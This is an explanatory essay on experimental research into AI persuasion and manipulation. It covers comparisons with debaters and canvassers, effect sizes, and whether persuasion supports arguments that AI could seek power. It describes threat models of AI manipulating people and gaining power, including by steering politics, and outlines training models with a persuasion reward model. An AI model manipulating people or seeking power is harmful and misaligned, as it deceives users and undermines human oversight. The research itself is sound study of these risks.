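# What AI Persuasion Shows About Turning Knowledge Learned from Text into Influence

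## What persuasion is taken to show about knowledge learned from text

AI persuasion is the use of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Researchers study it mainly through experiments in which participants discuss a question with a chatbot and rate their views before and after. The results interest people who run elections, sell things or investigate fraud, and they also serve as evidence in a broader argument about whether AI systems could gain power over people. Language models learn most of what they know from text, which contains a great deal about human beings in novels, memoirs, sales manuals and histories of court intrigue. The argument is that if a model can use that knowledge to influence the people it talks to, it may be able to use it to gain other kinds of power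 too.

In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), the interviewer asked Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, what he would tell people who propose simply turning off a malevolent system. Hinton answered that such systems will be able to manipulate people because they will have learned from every novel ever written and all the books by Machiavelli: "they'll know all that stuff. They'll know how to do it." Schwartz, in *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, quotes a similar remark by Hinton, that AI learned its manipulative skills "just from trying to predict the next word" in documents on the web. The weak point of this argument is the step from knowing "all that stuff" to knowing how to do it, and persuasion is one of the few areas where researchers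 can test that step directly.

### How a model gets from text to conversation

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and it produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a computer can check. Finally, the model receives a prompt, which is a set of written instructions given before or during a conversation, such as an instruction to argue for a particular policy.

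A model's textual social knowledge is what it has learned from text about people, argument, rhetoric and manipulation. Most of it presumably comes from pretraining, and it can include things nobody set out to teach. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns, for instance, that models may learn manipulative strategies from human writing and reproduce them without being told to.

But a persuasive conversation also draws on post-training, which gives a chatbot the fluent, attentive manner that raters like, and on the prompt, which may supply a strategy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, prompted their AI persuaders to rely on providing information, because earlier research had identified that strategy as the most effective. Persuasion under such a prompt shows that a model can carry out a good strategy, but not that it would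 have worked out the strategy from the text it was trained on.

### Persuasion as a route to power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, links persuasion to power. Carlsmith asks what an AI system would need before its attempts to gain power became worth taking seriously, and names three properties. One is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, "social persuasion/manipulation", and business, military and political strategy. Another property is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.

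The remaining property is strategic awareness. A system has it if the models it uses in planning represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world with reasonable accuracy. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could, and whether it uses the same understanding when it makes plans.

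The second half of that test matters for anything learned from text. Carlsmith thinks that training on large collections of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation, so he expects the understanding to come fairly easily, but he doesn't treat it as enough. Writing in 2021 about GPT-3, an early large language model, he said that even if a system like it had sophisticated models of the world, it would still have to *use* them in generating plans. A system that writes an excellent business plan on request may have no objective that the plan serves.

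Persuasion looks like a good test case because it is the item on Carlsmith's list closest to what models already do. The model reads and writes text, and researchers can measure the resulting change in a person within minutes. They cannot run randomised experiments on several thousand wars or corporate takeovers, but Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI has also already shown the skill, out-persuading expert humans in the same experiments.

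### Knowing that and knowing how

Knowing a fact differs from knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truthfully, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to do it. Language models can show a similar gap. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on decisions in a simulated market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but acted on one in only 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, acted correctly in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the set-up. Both models are well behind current ones, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The results still show that a language model can describe a correct strategy without acting on it, and that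 an experimenter can score the two abilities separately.

Persuasion by chat differs from a skill like swimming, though, because text contains many instances of persuasion itself, such as speeches, advertisements, begging letters and arguments on internet forums. Pretraining therefore exposes a model to examples of persuasion as well as descriptions of it, and the model later persuades by producing more text. Hinton seems to have this in mind when he says that AI "learned by example how to do it". Having such examples to learn from makes his inference more plausible for persuasion than for swimming. Persuasion is also a rather favourable test of the inference, because few other routes to power consist so completely of writing.

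### Persuasion and manipulation

Hinton speaks of manipulation, while most experiments measure persuasion. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, which includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, has open goals, and leaves the person free to think the matter over. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The study classes deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. It excludes coercion from persuasion because coercion works by forcibly restricting someone's options.

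*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "persuasion" for open appeals to conscious deliberation and treats manipulation as separate. The wider definition, which includes manipulation, suits the experiments better because a change in someone's rating shows that their view changed, but not how.

In an example from *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), a chatbot that explains what a £10 donation buys gives the donor a reason they can assess, while one that guilt-trips the donor is manipulating them. The same work shows why the line is hard to draw in general. A popular test, whether influence bypasses rational deliberation, would wrongly count ordinary testimony as manipulation, because people accept it without consciously reasoning about it, as when someone tells them the time. The test also misses some real manipulation. Researchers who count manipulative moves in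 a transcript therefore have to make contestable choices about what qualifies.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a conversation with a persuader or a neutral chat with an AI about a non-political topic, and everyone rated the policy again afterwards. If average agreement rose from 40 to 52 in the persuasion group and from 40 to 42 in the neutral group, the persuasive effect would be 10 percentage points. The other 2 points of the persuasion group's rise would probably have come anyway, from second thoughts or from the experience of taking a survey.

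That 10 is an average, so everyone may have moved 10 points, or a fifth of people may have moved 50 while the rest did not move. It does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides. For actions, the effect often is a difference in the share of people who act: if 25 in 100 sign a petition after a persuasive chat and 20 in 100 after a neutral one, the effect is 5 percentage points. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, where participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, one point was an extra penny donated per person on average.

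The comparison group matters as much as the scale. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that, like the chatbot, favoured one side, so their design measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading rather than the effect of persuasion compared with none. If such cards alone moved people from 40 to 47 in the example above, the chatbot's measured effect would shrink from 10 points to 5, even though the chatbot had moved people just as far.

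Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. If the standard deviation in the example is 25 points, an effect of 10 points is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a shift of 0.6 is also 0.4 standard deviations, so the two results can be compared. But the standardized effect also depends on who took part. If the first study had recruited a more like-minded group, with a standard deviation of 20, the same 10-point shift would be 0.5 standard deviations. Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Standardized Mean Differences*, warn that this sensitivity can distort both single estimates and the conclusions of reviews that pool them.

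### Three claims that need different evidence

The argument from reading to power runs together three claims:

1. A model trained on text can change people's minds and actions.
2. The model's knowledge of rhetoric and manipulation is what produces the change.
3. Success at persuasion predicts success at other routes to power.

One can accept the claim about changing minds and reject the other two. A loudspeaker, for example, makes a speech more effective but has no knowledge of rhetoric.

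Randomised experiments can settle whether models change minds and actions, at least under the conditions of the experiment. The case that they do is stronger if the effect holds against a fair comparison group, recurs across topics and countries, and extends to actions that require some sacrifice. It is weaker if the effect disappears outside the survey or appears in only one kind of participant. The evidence so far mostly supports persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and found that it could change both beliefs and behaviour, though results differed by country and subject. The larger doubt is whether such effects would occur in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce with people who aren't paid to continue.

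Explaining the change is harder, because a model brings facts, speed, patience and politeness to a conversation as well as whatever it knows about rhetoric, and any of these could contribute to its success. An experimenter has to vary one while holding the others constant. If knowledge of rhetoric causes the persuasion, then adding it should increase the effect when the facts stay the same, removing it should reduce the effect, and skilled use of known techniques should correlate with success. If persuasion instead varies with something else, the explanation is doubtful.

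In one such test, Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write messages of human length at human speed, and its 4.1-point lead over championship debaters, whom they had coached on the AI, fell to zero. Slowing a model down doesn't remove anything it has learned, so the lead must have come largely from how much it could write. The AI's fact-checkable claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of claims strongly predicted the persuasive effect across human and AI persuaders. Rhetorical knowledge may still help explain why the slowed model persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters did. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative moves did not consistently predict success, though this evidence is limited because counting moves doesn't measure how well the model made them. Still, both results are reasons to be more cautious about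 assuming that a model persuades the way Machiavelli would. More generally, Carlsmith points out that arguments of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so AI will need the ability too" have a poor track record.

The claim about other routes to power has two versions. In the first, persuasion is a *means* of gaining power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with strong persuasive abilities could gain further power by steering politics towards more data centres, lighter regulation and more concentrated power. Evidence for this would be a traceable chain in which a system persuades people to hand over money, votes or access, then uses what they provide. In the second version, persuasion is a *sign* of general social competence, so a good persuader should also be a good negotiator or manager. Evidence for this would be a correlation between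 persuasion scores and performance at those other tasks across many models of similar general ability, since more capable models tend to do better at most things.

The correlation may not be tight. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) observes that even deception, which is closely related to persuasion, requires different abilities, because a deceiver must work out what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent. An agent can be highly persuasive and bad at both. Some of Carlsmith's other routes to power are even less like persuasion. Gaining money, computing power, factories and new technology depends on a system's starting position and on physical processes that take time, and he calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". He also stresses that success depends on the opposition a system meets. Participants in persuasion studies have little to lose by agreeing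 and usually hear from only one side, whereas a rival negotiator loses money by giving way, and a government that notices an AI system gathering resources can try to stop it.

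## How AI models compare with human persuaders

Until about the middle of 2025, research broadly suggested that language models were roughly as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models directly with human persuaders or human-written messages. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided twelve comparisons. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average lead would be half a point, and the interval would run from about 1 point in the humans' favour to a little over 2 in the models'.

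The individual results varied a good deal, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. This isn't surprising, given how much the comparisons differed. Five of the twelve tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, seven used a single written message with no conversation, and two measured how effective people thought a message was rather than whether it changed their minds. In one study, GPT-4 debated people live and roughly matched human debaters when it had no personal data about its opponents.

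Hölbling and colleagues also tried to explain the disagreement statistically, and found that the type of model, the format and the topic together accounted for 82% of the variation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) uses this result to explain why newer studies, which test stronger models in live conversation, find AI more persuasive than humans. That may well be right, but the analysis fits five predictors to twelve data points. It also ranks the GPT-3 models as more persuasive than GPT-4 once format and topic are held constant, which is a good reason to believe Hölbling and colleagues' warning that the statistical model may be overfitted.

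### Paying people to persuade

In many early comparisons, the human persuaders had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, addressed this by running a quiz with money at stake. They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, and the other 354 acted as persuaders. Most quiz takers chatted during the quiz with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

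Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a paid human. These rates are slightly misleading as a measure of persuasion, because people often would have picked the right answer anyway. A better comparison is with the group who took the quiz alone and got 70% right. Arguments for correct answers raised scores to 78% with a human partner and 82% with Claude, while arguments for wrong answers lowered them to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. Claude therefore lowered scores about twice as much as the paid humans did, by 15 points against 8, although most people still resisted the wrong answers.

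The result depended on the model. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 achieved 62.6% compliance, compared with 59.3% for humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was, however, more persuasive than the humans when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is also weaker because Liu and colleagues reused the human results from their first experiment.

Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about 1 point per question, while the humans held steady. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. If a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their later compliance fell from 73% to 61%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made no noticeable difference. Quiz takers seem to have learned within ten questions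 to distrust the AI in particular. A single conversation gives people no chance to do so, which matters for interpreting the larger experiments below.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won because it sounded more certain. It used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and their frequency statistically accounted for part of its lead. But DeepSeek used even more of them and persuaded fewer people. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, a difference that matters more in later work.

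### Models from 2025 against campaign advertisements

By the second half of 2025, the comparison had begun to favor AI models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two experiments, in August and November 2025. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, chatbots arguing for the tuition policy raised support for it by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. An earlier experiment with an older Claude model in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

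The evidence on the minimum wage is less reliable. A technical fault replaced the human video advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from the earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots.

The chatbot also had advantages that an advertisement lacks. It wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, several times what anyone can say in an ad lasting under a minute, and it could respond to objections. The comparison is useful to a campaign manager deciding what to spend money on, but it is weaker evidence of whether the models persuade better than a person would in the same chat window.

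The second experiment compared newer models with each other. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used an instruction to rely on information, like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people taking the chatbot's side:

| Model | Both prompts together | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
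|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude is the most persuasive family and Grok the least. The first experiment, which used earlier Claude, GPT and Gemini models, gave much the same order. The gap between the top and bottom looks reliable. The claim that Claude beats GPT-5 is less reliable because it depends on averaging over the two prompts. GPT-5 did better than Claude with the plain prompt, but GPT-5's score nearly halved when it had to rely on information. An estimate of a model's persuasiveness based on one prompt could therefore be off by a factor of two.

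### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 in which human persuaders used the same chat interface as the AI and were strongly encouraged to win. A web application assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral chat. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The topics were ten UK policy proposals, and conversations lasted two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from the participant and one reply. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

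The researchers began with 132 ordinary Prolific workers, paid £12 an hour plus a £10 bonus for the top tenth, the same terms Liu and colleagues had offered. They then recruited three groups with proven skill. The first came from a four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations, and 87 of the top performers went on to face the AI. The second was 56 elite debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They had three weeks' notice, voted on which policy positions they expected to argue best, and received £30 an hour to research them. The third was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour.

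All the skilled groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which increased with how persuasive they were compared with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against the neutral chat (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
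| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The last two columns add up to about 13 points in every row, which is the AI's effect. The debaters' effect was a little under two-thirds of the AI's, and that of random laypeople was a little over a third. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI was more persuasive on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

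Averages could hide a few exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each human persuader. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. This is good evidence that people who beat the AI are rare, but weaker evidence about any one person, because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment and the statistical method pulls uncertain individual scores towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if every persuader had equalled it.

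The humans also do not seem to have simply chosen the wrong approach. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied on stories, their partner's values or listening more than on facts. Those conversations worked no better than the fact-led ones and were 6.0 points less effective than the AI's.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Good board game players have improved by studying the programs that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues tried the same with persuasion. They brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its prompt and see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's views. They could also pick any moment in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written there.

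After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 points in the first experiment alone.

A second group of participants talked to an AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Normally the AI produced 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Imposing a delay is simple, but models don't reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers corrected the limit every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the AI's average so far, and *p* the share of the data already collected, the next day's target is

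(*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

If the debaters averaged 51 words per message and the AI had averaged 61 over the first 40% of the conversations, the AI's target for the next day would be (51 − 0.4 × 61) ÷ 0.6, or about 44 words. In the end, the slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message, close to the coached debaters' 59 words and 110 seconds. The estimated difference in their persuasive effects was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

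*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) fairly describes this as giving the humans advantages and the AI handicaps until they drew level. The AI lost 4.2 points when it was slowed, less than its 6.0-point lead over the debaters before they were coached. The slowed AI would probably have kept a small lead over uncoached champions, though nobody compared them directly.

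The slowing test also changed message length and response speed together, so it cannot separate the effect of having less room for reasons from the effect of a dull 92-second wait. Participants' ratings suggest that the loss of content mattered more. They rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the full-speed AI for strength of argument and for how much they had learned, but the drop was about half as large for enjoyment and for feeling understood.

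### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive than humans because it makes more claims in a conversation. Their earlier work had found that the number of claims predicts persuasion. To test the idea here, they used an automated system to extract the factual claims from each message and check them against the web. They then plotted the average number of claims against the persuasive effect for the 13 conditions in their first two experiments, which were the human groups and the various AI models at full speed and slowed down. The logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the effects.

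That number describes 13 averages, each taken over hundreds of conversations. Averaging removes most of the noise from differences between individuals, so the averages can fall almost exactly on a line even if the number of claims explains little about the outcome of any single conversation. Only four of the conditions were human groups, and four points often fall close to a line by chance. The conditions also differed in many ways besides the number of claims. A model that makes more claims may also write more clearly, answer objections more fully and know more about the subject, and any of these, rather than the claims, could be what persuades people.

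The researchers have better evidence from individual conversations. When they adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders at full speed shrank to about 1 point and was no longer significant. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length isn't the only factor. But the number of claims depends partly on how the conversation goes. An interested participant asks more questions, hears more claims in reply and may have been more willing to change their mind from the start. Ruling this out would require an experiment that set the number of claims at random and kept everything else the same.

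The speed test comes closer to such an experiment, and its results don't fully fit the idea that the number of claims determines persuasion. When the AI went from about 37 claims to about 12, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points each time the number of claims halved. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to only 1.6 extra claims, so they made four or five per conversation. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have beaten them by three or four points, but the two tied. Either the debaters' claims were individually more persuasive, or the number of claims is a proxy for something else that persuades people.

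Chen and colleagues give another reason for caution. They had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of their conversations for ten persuasive strategies, and the use of explicit sources, evidence and numbers had no relation to how much people changed their minds. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. The ratings measured how prominent evidence was in a conversation, not how many claims it contained, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. A chatbot may also suggest actions only to people who are already changing their minds, which would produce the association even if the suggestions persuaded no one. Still, GPT-5's poor results with the information prompt are hard to reconcile with a rule that more information always persuades more.

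Confident style has held up less well than the number of claims as an explanation for the AI's persuasive advantage. In the newer experiments, the AI used fewer maximizers (words such as "completely") than the humans did, and adjusting for them left its advantage intact.

Participants did not penalise errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied, with a correlation of 0.05. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why making more claims helps. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item.

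### What a tie at human speed implies

A lead that comes from producing more claims faster is not evidence of better rhetoric, since a debater who could think and type that fast might do just as well. Letting debaters paste in passages prepared beforehand would test this directly, as the reverse of the slowing test. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop people using AI-written text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down.

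To produce 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour, the model needed knowledge of subjects like the minimum wage or the National Health Service, and it got most of that knowledge from text. The argument that AI will be powerful because it has read Machiavelli is about knowledge of people, so the AI's lead over the debaters gives that argument little support.

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, but it still had some advantages. It made more than twice as many claims, and its conversations ran for 6.4 turns compared with their 4.7, so it wrote about 350 words per conversation to their 280. The tie could mean that the model has learned to choose and frame arguments as well as debaters do, but its greater stock of facts may instead have made up for weaker rhetoric.

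Rhetorical skill may also make little difference in this setting. The world-class debaters beat the winners of an online tournament by only about 1 point, and coaching added about 1 more. Competitive debaters train to persuade judges in a hall, and that training may not help them much when they type to one stranger about council tax. If so, the AI's tie with them is less impressive than their competition records suggest. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that gave the AI and the debaters the same facts and the same number of turns, then compared how persuasively they used them.

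### Raising money for Save the Children

People can change a rating without caring much about the subject, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. They asked 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK to compete with Claude Opus 4.6 at persuading participants to donate to Save the Children from their £1 bonuses. The firm knew the cause well, having raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They prompted the AI to explain in concrete terms what individual donations achieve.

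Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who donated was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but donors gave about 13 pence more on average.

Linch objects that the threefold figure overstates the result because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble ordinary giving. The objection fits the firm's own records, which work out at about £36 per donor. Spending a bonus the researchers have just provided is very different from giving £36 of one's own money. The experiment does show that the AI can change more than what people say about their opinions. It doesn't show why the AI raised more money, because Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI only in the experiment on opinions.

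### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted their participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the policies a second time, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead was now 1.5 points.

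About 86% of the AI's effect had faded by the follow-up most of a year later, so a single conversation may do little to sway an election. But an effect of nearly 2 points remained from a 14-minute conversation, which is hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers. The follow-up is also evidence against the idea that the AI merely overwhelms people with text, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

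The effect on giving didn't measurably last. When participants in the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more of it. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers grew warier of the AI over ten questions, but they had caught it arguing for wrong answers, and someone discussing a policy may never get such clear evidence that the AI is wrong.

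### Text, strangers and volunteers

All of these human persuaders worked under conditions that suited the AI. They had to type, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments they couldn't start composing a reply until their partner's message arrived. People talk much faster than they type, so speech would narrow the gap in output. It would also add tone of voice and personal presence, though it is unclear how much these would help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages persuaded only slightly better as video than as text, and another study in which skilled listening over video did not increase persuasion.

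The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. Much real persuasion comes from friends, doctors or colleagues, whom the listener already trusts, and beating a stranger in a chat window is little evidence that an AI model could beat someone the listener trusts. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians either.

Finally, the participants had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to have a conversation, so neither the AI nor the human persuaders had to get anyone to stop and listen, which is a canvasser's first task. This is one reason Linch, who counts relationship-building, mass persuasion and holding attention as parts of the skill, places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional, well below where the chat experiments alone would put it. That estimate is based more on how little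 AI persuasion seems to be happening in the world than on any head-to-head test, and it covers a much wider job than the one the debaters lost at.

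## How model size, training, prompts and facts affect persuasion

To learn where an AI's persuasive ability comes from, researchers have to compare AI systems that differ in one respect at a time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of such comparisons in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which preceded the experiments with debaters. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults on Prolific. Most participants discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers randomly assigned the model, its prompt and, in two of the three studies, its training. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. They could leave after two turns without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine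 minutes.

The newest models in the study were GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. All are well behind current models, so the exact figures are dated, but the comparisons are still evidence of how much persuasiveness comes from pretraining and how much developers and users add later.

### Model size

Pretraining compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into pretraining. It grows with the size of the model and with the amount of text the model learns from. To see what it contributes, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten openly available models from the Qwen and Llama families and gave them all the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations that had nothing to do with persuasion. The smallest, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside a model), moved people by 1.2 percentage points. The largest, a Llama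 model with 405 billion, moved them by 8.7. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits these models fairly well:

effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀ *C*

Here *C* is the pretraining compute in units of 10²¹ operations, and each tenfold increase in *C* adds 1.83 points. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, *C* is about 720, so the line predicts 0.43 + 1.83 × 2.86, or about 5.7 points. The measured effect was 5.2 points.

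Between the smallest and largest of these models, pretraining made a difference of about 7.5 points, more than twice the biggest gain from post-training in the study. This is consistent with the main conclusion of Hackenburg and colleagues, that the persuasive power of AI in the near future will depend more on post-training and prompts than on scale, because their conclusion is about what would make the best models of 2025 more persuasive. If the trend across all the models holds, ten times as much compute would add only 1.6 points to a leading model's 10.6, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, already differed by 3.5 points, and the researchers believe that only their post-training differed.

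That belief is reasonable but hard to check, because OpenAI does not disclose how it trains its models. Secrecy also makes it hard to measure the effect of scale among commercial models. For those, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, which includes both no gain and the full gain found among the open models. Grok 3, probably the largest model in the study, had an effect of 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 GPT-4o.

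It is also unclear why extra compute makes models more persuasive. A larger model has learned more facts, writes more coherently and follows instructions better, and it has presumably learned more about people too. An automated checker rated 40% of the smallest Qwen model's factual claims as accurate, compared with 74% of the largest Llama model's. The results for open models are good evidence that pretraining matters, but they don't show which part of the training text mattered.

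### Conversation compared with a single message

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 more. In both cases, the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, even though it could not respond to the reader.

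A month later, the researchers asked participants in the first study for their views again. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which Hackenburg and colleagues describe as durable change. The message's effect had faded less. It was now 3.0 points, compared with 3.2 for the corresponding conversation, so nearly all of the advantage of conversation had gone. These later estimates are imprecise enough that the study could have missed a remaining lead of about a point. Even so, the ability to answer a particular person's objections seems to account for a minority of the immediate effect and perhaps for very little of what lasts.

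### Training on people's reactions

Ordinary post-training rewards replies that people like. Hackenburg and colleagues tried training that aimed at persuasion directly, in four steps:

1. They collected conversations in which an AI tried to persuade someone, along with that person's ratings before and after.
2. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 9,270 of the most successful conversations. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write replies like the ones in the examples.
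3. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to look at a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. A model that scores outputs in this way is a *reward model*.
4. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn (20 in the last study). The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

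If *h* is the conversation so far, *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the candidate replies and *R* is the reward model's prediction, the selection rule is

chosen reply = arg max *R*(*h*, *r*ᵢ), over *i* = 1, …, *k*

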